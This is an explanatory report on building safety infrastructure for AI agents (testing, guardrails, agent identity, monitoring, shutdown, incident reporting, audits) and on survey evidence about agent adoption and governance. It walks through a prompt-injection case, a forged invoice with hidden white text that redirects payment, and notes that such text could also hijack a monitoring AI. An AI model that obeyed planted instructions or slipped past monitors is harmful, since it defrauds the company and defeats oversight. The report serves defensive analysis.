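# Can safety infrastructure for AI agents be built before companies deploy agents at scale?

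## What is safety infrastructure for AI agents, and what would it mean to build it first?

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using software tools, with limited human direction. Most current agents run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which other software connects to email, databases, web browsers or payment systems. Safety infrastructure for agents means the shared tools, institutions and rules for testing, restraining, identifying, monitoring and auditing them. Much of it is unfinished, and companies are already using agents. Whether the infrastructure can be built first depends a good deal on what "first" means.

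### An agent that pays invoices

A company that receives 500 invoices a month might set up an agent to process them. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads the attachment, picks out the supplier, amount and bank account, looks up the purchase order, and checks that the warehouse recorded the delivery. It then sends a payment instruction to the bank and enters the payment in the accounts. If the amounts differ, it writes to the supplier. The model generates each step from the goal and what it has read so far, rather than following an order that someone set in advance for every case.

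A chatbot could read the same invoice and report that it matches the order, but a clerk would still have to make the payment. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, write that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly. An ordinary payment script can also pay without a clerk, but it stops unless three fields match. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that agents can adapt to under-specified instructions, unlike traditional software. This adaptability lets the agent handle an invoice in Portuguese or one that combines two orders, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might do.

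The boundary between agents and other AI systems is blurry. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It rises with the complexity of the goal and the environment, with adaptability, and with how far the system can work unsupervised. Staufer and colleagues needed a yes-or-no test for their index, so they required, among other things, at least three tool calls without human intervention and the ability to change things on a computer as well as read them. The invoice agent easily meets both requirements.

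### The parts of the infrastructure

Testing starts before release with evaluations, which are structured tests of what an agent can do, or of how often it fails or misbehaves. An evaluation of the invoice agent would include ordinary invoices, duplicates, wrong totals and forgeries. Shavit and colleagues warn that rare errors compound over a long sequence of actions. If each invoice takes ten steps, and each step goes right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole invoice goes right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. About 48 of the month's 500 invoices would then go wrong somewhere. The white paper suggests testing subtasks separately, giving priority to high-risk actions such as financial transactions, and then testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

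A guardrail is a technical limit on what an agent takes in, puts out or does. The invoice agent needs guardrails partly because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. A forger might add a line in white type at the foot of an invoice, giving a "new" bank account for a known supplier. A standing instruction to ignore such lines is weak protection. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training body, and staff of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells security tools. They recommend that a separate program check every tool call and refuse whatever the company has not expressly allowed. The payment service would then reject any account missing from the supplier file, however convincing the invoice,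 and would pass large payments to a person.

The same guidance warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, a channel to the outside world and exposure to untrusted content all at once. The invoice agent as described has all three, which is a fair reason to split it so that the component that reads invoices cannot pay them.

Safety infrastructure also includes a separate identity for each agent. The quickest way to set up the invoice agent is to give it the accounts clerk's password, but then the bank's records will show that the clerk made every payment. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, describes such sharing as already common and calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. A separate identity also makes it practical to apply least privilege, which means giving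 an agent only the access its current task needs. The invoice agent may read purchase orders and pay existing suppliers, but it may not add a supplier or change a bank account. An attacker who hijacks it can perhaps make it pay a real supplier twice, but cannot make it pay a stranger.

Logs record each document the agent reads and each tool it calls, and monitoring means someone reads the logs in time to act on them. People cannot keep up with a busy agent, so Shavit and colleagues propose using a second AI system as a monitor. They also note that the planted text that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too, when the monitor reads the same invoice. The logs must be stored where the agent cannot edit them. In October 2026, NIST published ten design principles for agent identity, including a tamper-evident trail, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity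 and authorization*.

Stopping an agent may leave a job half done, whether the company withdraws only its payment credentials or shuts it down completely. If someone stops the invoice agent after the bank has paid but before the accounts show the payment, the next run may pay the invoice again. Shavit and colleagues therefore want agents to prepare a fallback procedure in advance. Chan and colleagues add rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. Rollbacks work better for ledger entries than for money that has left the country.

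Incident reporting tells people about failures they can act on. If a forged invoice succeeds, the platform and the model developer need to know, because the same hidden line may work on their other customers. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published practices for handling agent incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security vendor, objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves out the outside companies that such agents have hit. He has a commercial interest in the matter, but the document's stated audience supports his main point.

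The last part is the audit, in which someone independent of the team that built or runs the agent examines it against stated criteria. An auditor might trace 200 payments from invoice to bank, give the agent some forged invoices, and check that withdrawing its credentials stops the payments. A company's internal auditors can meet this definition, but an audit by an outside organisation matters more to a supplier or bank that has no reason to trust the company's word.

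### Who supplies each part

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among the model developer, the "system deployer" who builds and operates the agent, and the user. Several firms often share one of these roles. In the invoice case an AI laboratory trains the model, a platform such as Microsoft Copilot Studio supplies the connections to email and accounts, and the company configures the result. A plausible division of labour looks like this:

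| Part | Main suppliers | What the deploying company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Model developer for the model, platform for the tools | Test the agent on its own invoices |
| Guardrails | Model developer and platform | Set payment limits and permitted payees |
| Identity and permissions | Platform and identity-software vendors, using shared standards | Decide what the agent may touch |
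| Logs and monitoring | Platform | Read the alerts and keep the records |
| Means of stopping | Platform, with the data-centre operator as a backstop | Name who may stop the agent, and rehearse it |
| Incident reporting | Government or industry bodies, for the channel | Notice the failure and report it |
| Outside audit | Audit firms and specialist testers, with criteria from standards bodies or government | Open its systems to the auditor |

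Because several parties shape what an agent does, each can easily blame another when it causes harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked for supplies to bake a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have required human consent. They propose that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. The deploying company also relies on evidence from upstream developers, but little of it is public. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they studied.

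In the US government, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary standards and houses a testing centre, CAISSI. According to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) recorded the plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The latest name reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order does not change the legal definition of AI, so an "SI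 agent" in a federal document is an AI agent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. METR, a US research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Neither exists to check an individual company's agent, such as one that processes invoices.

### Where the idea came from

The worry that technology develops faster than legislatures, regulators and courts respond is older than AI agents. Marchant and Allenby called this "the pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 collection. When it occurs, some new products fall under rules written for older ones, and others fall under no rules.

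In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven safety practices for agents. These are assessing whether an agent suits its task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some, setting cautious defaults, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, tracing it to a responsible person, and keeping the ability to interrupt it. They listed open questions for each practice and said that the seven were not sufficient. They expected that protecting agents from hijacking, as in the forged invoice example, would need new practices, and they did not include any method for it.

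Chan and colleagues define "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their environments. They compare it to road safety, which involves traffic lights and roundabouts as well as driver training. Training a model to be careful with money is like training a driver, while a payment service that rejects unknown accounts is more like a traffic light. Safety infrastructure in the wider sense also includes test methods, auditors and laws.

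They argue that work on this infrastructure can prepare society for more advanced agents, but they do not want it all built at once. Devices that enforce commitments between agents, for example, are most useful when agents can negotiate complex agreements, and infrastructure for distant capabilities could wait. This is a sensible limit on building first, but it requires someone to judge which capabilities are distant, and such judgements about AI have often been wrong.

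### A ladder of maturity

"Built" can mean anything from a paper to a working routine. Agent identity shows the range:

1. Research prototype: a team has shown that the safeguard can work. A laboratory demonstration of an agent ID that a second company's software can verify would count.
2. Product: a company can buy the safeguard or switch it on. NIST reported in August 2026 that many vendors were building registries and credentials for agents.
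3. Agreed standard: different products do the job in compatible ways, and a buyer can state what counts as having it. Inside companies, agents can already use OAuth 2.0, an established protocol for delegating access. For consumers' agents, NIST describes the work on credentials bound to a user's identity as still in its early phases.
4. Independent checking: someone other than the vendor and the user has tested whether the safeguard does what the vendor claims.
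5. Routine coverage: most of the agents in use have the safeguard, and someone has checked that it works on them.

Coverage is the share of a company's deployed agents that have a given safeguard and have had it checked. If a company runs 200 agents, has given 120 of them their own identities and has verified 30 of those, its coverage is 15 percent. A company that cannot list its agents cannot calculate this figure. The figure can also mislead, since covering 199 agents that summarise meetings does not make up for missing one that pays bills. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends rating agents by autonomy, breadth of permissions and sensitivity of data, and treating any agent that can start a transaction as a highly privileged identity. Coverage is more informative when a company reports it separately for these highly privileged agents.

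Safeguards do not always move through the stages in order. NIST's ten principles set out what an agent identity system should do, but NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every one. A safeguard that has reached a late stage may still be weak. For example, a filter can run on every agent in a company and still let some planted instructions through.

### Three meanings of "before"

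The most demanding version of "before large-scale deployment" is that the infrastructure should be ready before most companies use agents. The spread of agents through the economy already has a head start. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Experimenting is far from routine use, but a safeguard that was a research prototype at that point still had several stages of development ahead of it while companies were already trying agents out.

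In another version, the deadline depends on what an agent is allowed to do, and each new power is granted only once the safeguards it needs are in place. The invoice agent might spend three months only reading invoices and flagging errors, then draft payments for a clerk to release, then pay known suppliers up to a limit. Six national cyber agencies took roughly this position in May 2026 in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD’s ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, they recommend security controls from the outset and gradual deployment that starts with lower-risk tasks. They also tell organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, since these may carry less risk. For a company whose invoices all look alike, that could well mean the old payment script. In this version, there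 can still be time to build safeguards after agents are widely deployed, provided that most of them cannot yet do much harm.

In the narrowest version, the company sets a gate for each deployment, a condition it must show it has met before it widens an agent's use or powers. The invoice agent does not go live until it has passed. A careful company can do this now, on its own, with parts of the infrastructure. Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks and oversight layers, which let a person intervene in an agent's actions, are useful even if few others adopt them. Agent IDs, however, help only if the other party can recognise them. The company can cap its agent's payments itself, but it cannot make its bank or suppliers verify the agent's identity.

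So the answer could be "yes" for one firm's invoice agent in a year when it was "no" for the economy as a whole. It is unclear how many firms would make the effort. Shavit and colleagues describe adoption races, in which a company feels pressure to skip its own checks because a rival is using unsupervised agents. The temptation is strong because an agent can do well on average and fail only in rare, important cases. A gate that delays deployment by three months is hard to defend when a competitor's agent appears to be working fine, unless a bank, insurer, customer or regulator requires it.

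Even if every agent had to pass a safety test before deployment, many could still fail at the same time. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A thousand companies could each test their invoice agent carefully and find an acceptable failure rate, yet all be vulnerable in the same week to the same instruction hidden in white text on an invoice. Shavit and colleagues call these correlated failures, and point out that they can overwhelm the staff a company keeps to handle occasional mistakes. A company testing alone is unlikely to detect this risk, so part of the protection has to come from monitoring across many companies.

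## How widely have companies already deployed agents?

By mid-2026, 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were "scaling" AI agents in at least one part of the business, according to people who work there. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure from the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered between 4 May and 8 June. Nearly all the growth came from these large companies, where the share was 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share barely changed, at 22 percent.

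The shares for any single business function are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey's figures for all respondents: 12 percent are scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. These figures are consistent with the 40 percent because they include smaller companies and because different companies start in different functions. By a rough calculation, 28 percent of all respondents work at companies that are scaling agents, and the figures for McKinsey's eleven functions add up to 84 percent, so a company that is scaling agents does so in about three functions on average.

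### What "scaling" means

McKinsey sorts companies into four groups: not using agents, experimenting, piloting, and "at least scaling". The report doesn't define how many agents, users or transactions make a pilot count as scaling, so each respondent decides. A bank with 400 agents working on customer accounts could give the same answer as a manufacturer that has extended one meeting-summary agent from one office to three. The survey defines agents more strictly and lists chatbots separately.

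Of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs and whose rank the report gives, 72 percent are top executives or senior managers. They should know whether their company has a budget for agents, but they are less likely to know whose password an agent uses or whether anybody reads its logs. Some will overstate progress, and others will miss agents that their staff have set up without asking. Even an accurate answer would leave out how many agents the company runs, what they can change, and how many have working safeguards.

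### All American firms, and all AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is broader. It covers employers of every size outside farming, and asks only whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 18 percent. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, as reported by TechInformed, puts it at just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Older figures are not comparable because the Census Bureau widened the question in November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. Before then, the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

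These figures cover any use of AI, not just agents, so a shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts as a user. The share of US firms that use agents should therefore be well under 21 percent. That limit is uncertain because only about 10 percent of the firms approached for the bureau's detailed AI questions responded, though that was still some 117,000 businesses, and because workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. Large firms also employ a disproportionate share of workers, and when firms are weighted by employment, the 18 percent in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rises to 32 percent.

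Other surveys of large companies have produced bigger headlines. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, reports that 62 percent of large enterprises run agents. PYMNTS, a payments news and research firm, found in November 2026 that 89 percent of large US companies use agentic AI. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) gives 85 percent, but SnapLogic sells software for connecting agents to business systems, and its figure includes companies that merely call themselves ready. Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts:

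| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff of organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff of smaller organisations | The same | 22% |
| Blake, on KPMG | Large enterprises | Running agents | 62% |
| SnapLogic (vendor) | 1,000 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Germany | Deploying agents at scale, or fully prepared to | 85% |
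| PYMNTS | Large US companies | Using agentic AI | 89% |
| TechInformed, on Census data | US employers of all sizes | Using any AI | Just over 21% |

### How much agents do, and for how long

Developers' usage records do not depend on executives' memories, but each developer sees only its own products and has an interest in showing that people use them.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) cites the company's count of more than 5 million. Only 17.3 percent of active users on business accounts, and fewer than 1 percent on personal accounts, had used Codex in the previous 28 days, while the rest used only ChatGPT.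 The business users who adopted Codex used it heavily enough that it produced 63.3 percent of the text, measured in tokens, that the two products generated for business accounts.

Some of this use is barely agentic. About 40 percent of Codex turns in one week of June called no outside tool. But more than 10 percent of users had three or more Codex agents running at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year. The agent may finish such a task much faster.

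Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs after each user instruction before it stops. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand runs lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, though that threshold then fell slightly as new users arrived.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This is a serious gap because agents that run with nobody in the conversation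 most need monitoring.

The total number of agents is harder to determine. Anthropic sees the requests that customers' software sends to its models, but cannot reliably tell which requests come from the same agent.

### What companies let agents touch

For its February study, Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' own agents. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. The other 200,000 or so came from agents with no visible safeguard, though the true number without one may be smaller because customers can add checks that Anthropic does not see. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls. The share was 87 percent on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 percent, looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

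Surveys about agents' permissions contradict each other. In the PYMNTS study, 78 percent of companies would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20 percent would let them complete tasks with approval or act alone. In SnapLogic's survey, 77 percent of respondents said that agents have, or would have, full or extensive access to the data and systems they need. That figure includes planned access, and SnapLogic sells agent connections, so it benefits if companies believe such access is common. But the PYMNTS figure is hard to reconcile with the use of coding agents, which edit files and run commands. Its respondents may have been thinking of office assistants. Neither survey is a good substitute for an inventory of what agents can access.

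Some evidence suggests that companies are pulling back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. VentureBeat asked whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests, without human review. The share that already allowed some such changes or were preparing to within a year fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The fall may partly reflect differences in who responded, and 56 percent is still a majority.

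### The case that adoption is slower than the headlines suggest

Sceptics can point to AI's limited financial returns. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,002 chief information officers and technology executives by the research firm Gartner. Only 13 percent said AI had brought their company significant or transformational value, and about one AI project in five succeeds. McKinsey found that 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, the same as a year before, and that running costs had constrained AI use at about one company in five. Executives also tend to expect too much of AI. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later 14 percent said it had.

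Two Gartner forecasts often cited in this debate point in opposite directions. One, Gartner (2025), predicted that 40 percent of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent. The forecast period is now ending, and the prediction remains unconfirmed. Adoption surveys cannot confirm or refute it, because they count companies while the forecast counts software products. A supplier can add an agent to a product without any customer switching it on, so the forecast could come true with little change in how companies work.

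The other forecast, which Blake cites, is that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of unclear value and failures of governance. SnapLogic's finding that 54 percent of enterprises have abandoned AI projects over unclear value can't be compared directly with this forecast, because it counts companies rather than projects and includes any company that dropped even one project out of fifty. A high cancellation rate also would not necessarily mean fewer agents. If companies start twice as many projects and cancel 40 percent of them, more agents survive than before.

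On balance, the sceptic is right that most companies do not run agents at scale and that most agents work in short bursts on software. But the heaviest users are moving further ahead. *Enterprise signals* reports that in January the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers by AI use generated 2.6 times as much output per active user as typical customers, and by the latest count 8.3 times as much. Anthropic also concludes that today's models could already handle more autonomy than people give them, so companies could widen agents' powers quickly by changing settings, without waiting for a better model. They may still be slow to do so.

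### Which windows have closed

Most large companies already use agents by the looser measures, so it is too late to build the infrastructure before most of them do. By McKinsey's measure, it is nearly too late. If the share of large companies in the scaling phase rises another 13 points, as it did last year, it will reach 53 percent by mid-2027. One year's change is a poor basis for a forecast, but it suggests that little time is left. There is more time before most small companies, and so most US employers, use agents, since only about a fifth of firms use any AI.

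If the deadline for safety infrastructure depends on what agents are allowed to do, it has passed for writing and running code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The deadline is approaching for changes to live systems, judging by the VentureBeat surveys and the share of Claude Code sessions spent on deploying, configuring and monitoring software, which rose from 14 to 21 percent between October 2025 and April 2026.

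Most companies do not yet seem to use agents to make payments. Finance made up no more than a few percent of Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic's study did find agents trading cryptocurrency with little supervision, but its data did not show whether the trades were real. Among the top third of companies in PYMNTS's index, 46 percent use AI for invoice processing and reconciliation, but that includes systems that read an invoice and leave the payment to a clerk. In health, Anthropic found agents retrieving patient records, mostly under close instruction, with an average autonomy score of 3.2 out of 10. There is very little evidence for power, water and other infrastructure. The closest figure is McKinsey's 3 percent for manufacturing, which is a poor substitute. All of this could have changed since Anthropic took its sample in early 2026.

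If "before" means a safety check before each deployment, companies still have time to check every agent they have not yet launched and every power they have not yet granted. Agents already in use need checking after deployment, and few companies seem ready to withdraw one. In Gartner's survey, 31 percent had rules for stopping a pilot before it went live, and 17 percent had rules for dropping a low-value AI project that was already running.

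Users can also give an agent more autonomy without anyone in the company deciding to. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action. New users turn this off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is above 40 percent. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, so many are probably still watching it. But a company that checked the agent on its first day, with approvals on, may later be running it with approvals often off.

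## How can anyone tell that safety work is behind?

Measuring a safety lag requires knowing when agents reached a given level of use and when the safeguards for that level were working. Suppose companies began routinely letting agents change live systems in March 2026 but don't get a tested way to undo those changes until September 2027. The lag would be 18 months. Until the safeguard arrives, an observer can say only that the lag is at least as long as the time since March 2026.

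Measuring how far safety work lags behind deployment requires a date for each, and almost nobody has both. Standards and laws have a date of issue, but guardrails and monitoring spread gradually from company to company. The usual evidence is therefore two percentages, such as the share of companies that use agents and the smaller share that have controls. The gap between these percentages can grow while the lag stays the same. If 10, 20 and then 40 percent of companies use agents in three successive years, and working controls always follow exactly one year behind, the gap widens from 10 points in the second year to 20 in the third. Twice as many companies are then using agents without working controls, although the lag is still one year.

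The available evidence consists of what developers disclose, what deploying companies say about themselves, how many agents a safeguard covers, and how long failures go unnoticed.

### What developers disclose

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept prominent general-purpose products that a customer can use without programming: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Each annotator covered a category of facts across all 30 agents, which helped keep the standard consistent, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry.

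Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of them, or 56 percent. The missing share was 66 percent for enterprise agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. A company that wants an agent to process invoices would probably buy from the enterprise group, where public safety information is scarcest. Developers disclosed much more about other subjects. Of all 1,350 entries, 227 were blank, so if both counts define blanks the same way, only about 8 percent of the entries outside safety were missing.

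Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results. The team found documented third-party testing for three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex. Four agents had their own system card, which is a developer's account of a system's abilities, risks and test results: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

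Buyers may learn little even when a company discloses its safety testing. HubSpot discloses that an outside firm, PacketLabs, did penetration testing on its Breeze agents, in which hired specialists try to break in. HubSpot does not publish the method or the results, so customers know that the agents were tested but not how they performed.

The index is a seriously limited measure of safety because the team read public documents and tested nothing. They use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed absence. A developer with thorough private tests can therefore have more blank entries than one with weak tests and a long system card. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The annotators also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, and excluded specialised agents and those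 that companies use only internally.

The index is good evidence that buyers cannot check most agents from public documents, but much weaker evidence that developers have not tested them. The difference may not matter much to a bank deciding whether to accept payments from a customer's agent, since the bank cannot rely on a test it has never seen.

It is also hard to tell whether disclosure is improving. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024. It found public results of internal safety evaluations for 7.5 percent of them and of external evaluations for 9 percent. A year later, the shares were at most 17 percent and 10 percent. But 18 of the 67 earlier systems were academic projects, while the later edition selected systems mainly for public interest and the size or standing of the developer. That change may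 account for some or all of the improvement.

### What companies say about themselves

In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21 percent of companies reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people at director level or above in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It is a consulting firm that sells advice on such governance. The report puts the figure under the heading "AI agents are scaling faster than the guardrails", but does not give the survey question or define "mature" next to the figure.

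In the same survey, 23 percent of companies used agents at least moderately and 25 percent did not use them at all. A company with no agents has little need for a mature way of governing them, so some of the 79 percent without one may not be behind. The relevant figure is the share of companies using agents that are among the 21 percent with mature governance. If every company answered both questions, anywhere from none to 91 percent of the companies with at least moderate use could have mature governance.

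The stronger reason for concern is that 74 percent of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years. Companies often expect too much of AI, but even half that growth would take adoption well beyond 21 percent.

Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) reports a more striking contrast from Optro, which has its own AI governance business. Optro found that 58 percent of business leaders thought their controls were keeping pace with AI adoption, while only 18 percent had active measures to reduce the risks. It combined four surveys of audit, risk, compliance and security professionals, conducted between February 2025 and May 2026. The figures suggest that at least 40 percent of leaders are mistaken about their own companies only if the same people supplied both, which the newspaper does not report. It also gives no sample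 sizes.

Optro also reported that nearly 30 percent of organisations had never tested how they would cope with failures of AI agents, such as loss of control. This figure is easier to interpret because asking whether a test happened leaves less room for opinion than asking about keeping pace.

In a larger and more recent survey, the market research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 3,600 business decision-makers in August and September 2026, all at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 87 percent wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* confirms that Avanade, a technology consultancy, paid for the research. In 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI adoption grows amid falling trust in AI outputs* described Avanade as advising clients on governance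 and seeing business opportunities in AI and cyber security.

The 87 percent figure does not show that controls are missing. The question covers approval as well as monitoring, and 87 percent of respondents also said their company must authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive. Some of the demand for better controls may be a demand for quicker approval. The survey also covers chatbots, predictive analytics and older forms of automation, so much of it is not about agents.

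Its questions about present practice are more informative. According to The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy*, 29 percent of respondents across all markets said their organisation required explicit human approval before generative AI acted, while 19 percent said the AI completed defined processes without routine approval. Pogorelec reports that 25 percent of companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. She gives no figure for slower companies, so it is unclear whether speed caused the problem.

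### Why the surveys err in both directions

Companies that sell a remedy sponsor many of these surveys. Kore.ai, which sells software for building and managing agents, surveyed more than 400 IT leaders whose companies were running agents. IT Brew reports that 72 percent said agents were operating with unmanaged risk, and 82 percent said agents were taking consequential actions without proper human oversight. Those figures may well reflect what respondents said, but a sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers go into the press release. Few managers would deny that their controls could be better. In the Avanade survey, 94 percent said governance and risk management needed further development, and that figure could easily stay above 90 percent even as safeguards improve.

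Vendor-sponsored surveys are still useful because they cover agents' permissions and unauthorised agents, while official statistics often record only whether a company uses AI. Their figures are most useful for comparing groups within a survey, or answers to the same question from one year to the next, because the sponsor's influence on the wording then affects both of the figures being compared.

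The meaning of "governance" also changes from survey to survey. Creatio's *The State of Enterprise AI Adoption*, from a vendor of business software and AI agents, reports that 29 percent of organisations have "fully established" AI governance and another 44 percent have partly established it. ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* describes a KPMG survey in which 55 percent have a "formal AI management infrastructure". Deloitte's 21 percent applies only to autonomous agents. A company with a written AI policy and a committee but no list of its agents might reasonably count itself among KPMG's 55 percent but not Deloitte's 21. Treated as a series, the three figures would misleadingly suggest that governance had improved enormously within about a year.

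Surveys differ just as widely on whether controls are keeping pace. Thoughtworks' *Global CIO Survey 2026* (2026), from another technology consultancy, found that 88 percent of 3,200 chief information officers thought AI adoption was moving faster than governance structures could adapt, whereas 58 percent of Optro's respondents thought controls were keeping pace. The difference may partly reflect who answered. In the Thoughtworks survey, 90 percent of chief information officers said central IT would ultimately be blamed for security or compliance failures caused by AI tools that other departments had bought. Expecting that blame gives them good reason to notice a gap and some reason to complain about one.

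Surveys can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. In TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, an executive at Exabeam, a security vendor, argues that Deloitte's finding reveals a self-assessment problem. He says companies write principles and set up review boards, then record a risk as "mitigated" while the agent keeps its broad permissions and nobody monitors it. A manager who has read the policy can honestly rate the safeguards as mature. The argument is persuasive, but the executive then describes the 21 percent as companies where every agent has a defined scope and a named owner. Deloitte's figure can't support that description because it comes from the same kind of self-assessment he distrusts.

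Veja reported that 79.6 percent of the 230 Brazilian managers in the Avanade survey said their company presented itself publicly as more mature in AI than it was. *Thinking Ahead Series 2026* (2026), from the technology services company UST, warns that its own survey data reflect what senior leaders believe and intend, which may differ from what happens in practice.

Confidence in AI safeguards is a poor substitute for checking them. Osterman Research surveyed 750 people across the Americas, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa for *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which was commissioned by AvePoint, a seller of data-governance software. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 82.7 percent were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI. Yet 72 percent of the very confident group and 62 percent of the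 extremely confident group had experienced unauthorised access in the past year. Confidence may still carry some information, since the rate was lower in the most confident group.

The sponsor's interest makes the problem look worse in most of these results, while respondents' ignorance and pride make it look better. Nobody knows how large either error is, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

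### How many agents a safeguard covers

Coverage can be measured without defining "mature", but this requires an inventory of agents and a record of checks. The inventory is often incomplete. In the AvePoint survey, 21.1 percent of organisations could not account for agents that employees use without approval. Deloitte interviewed an AI leader who discovered that the company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models because teams had developed them without central tracking.

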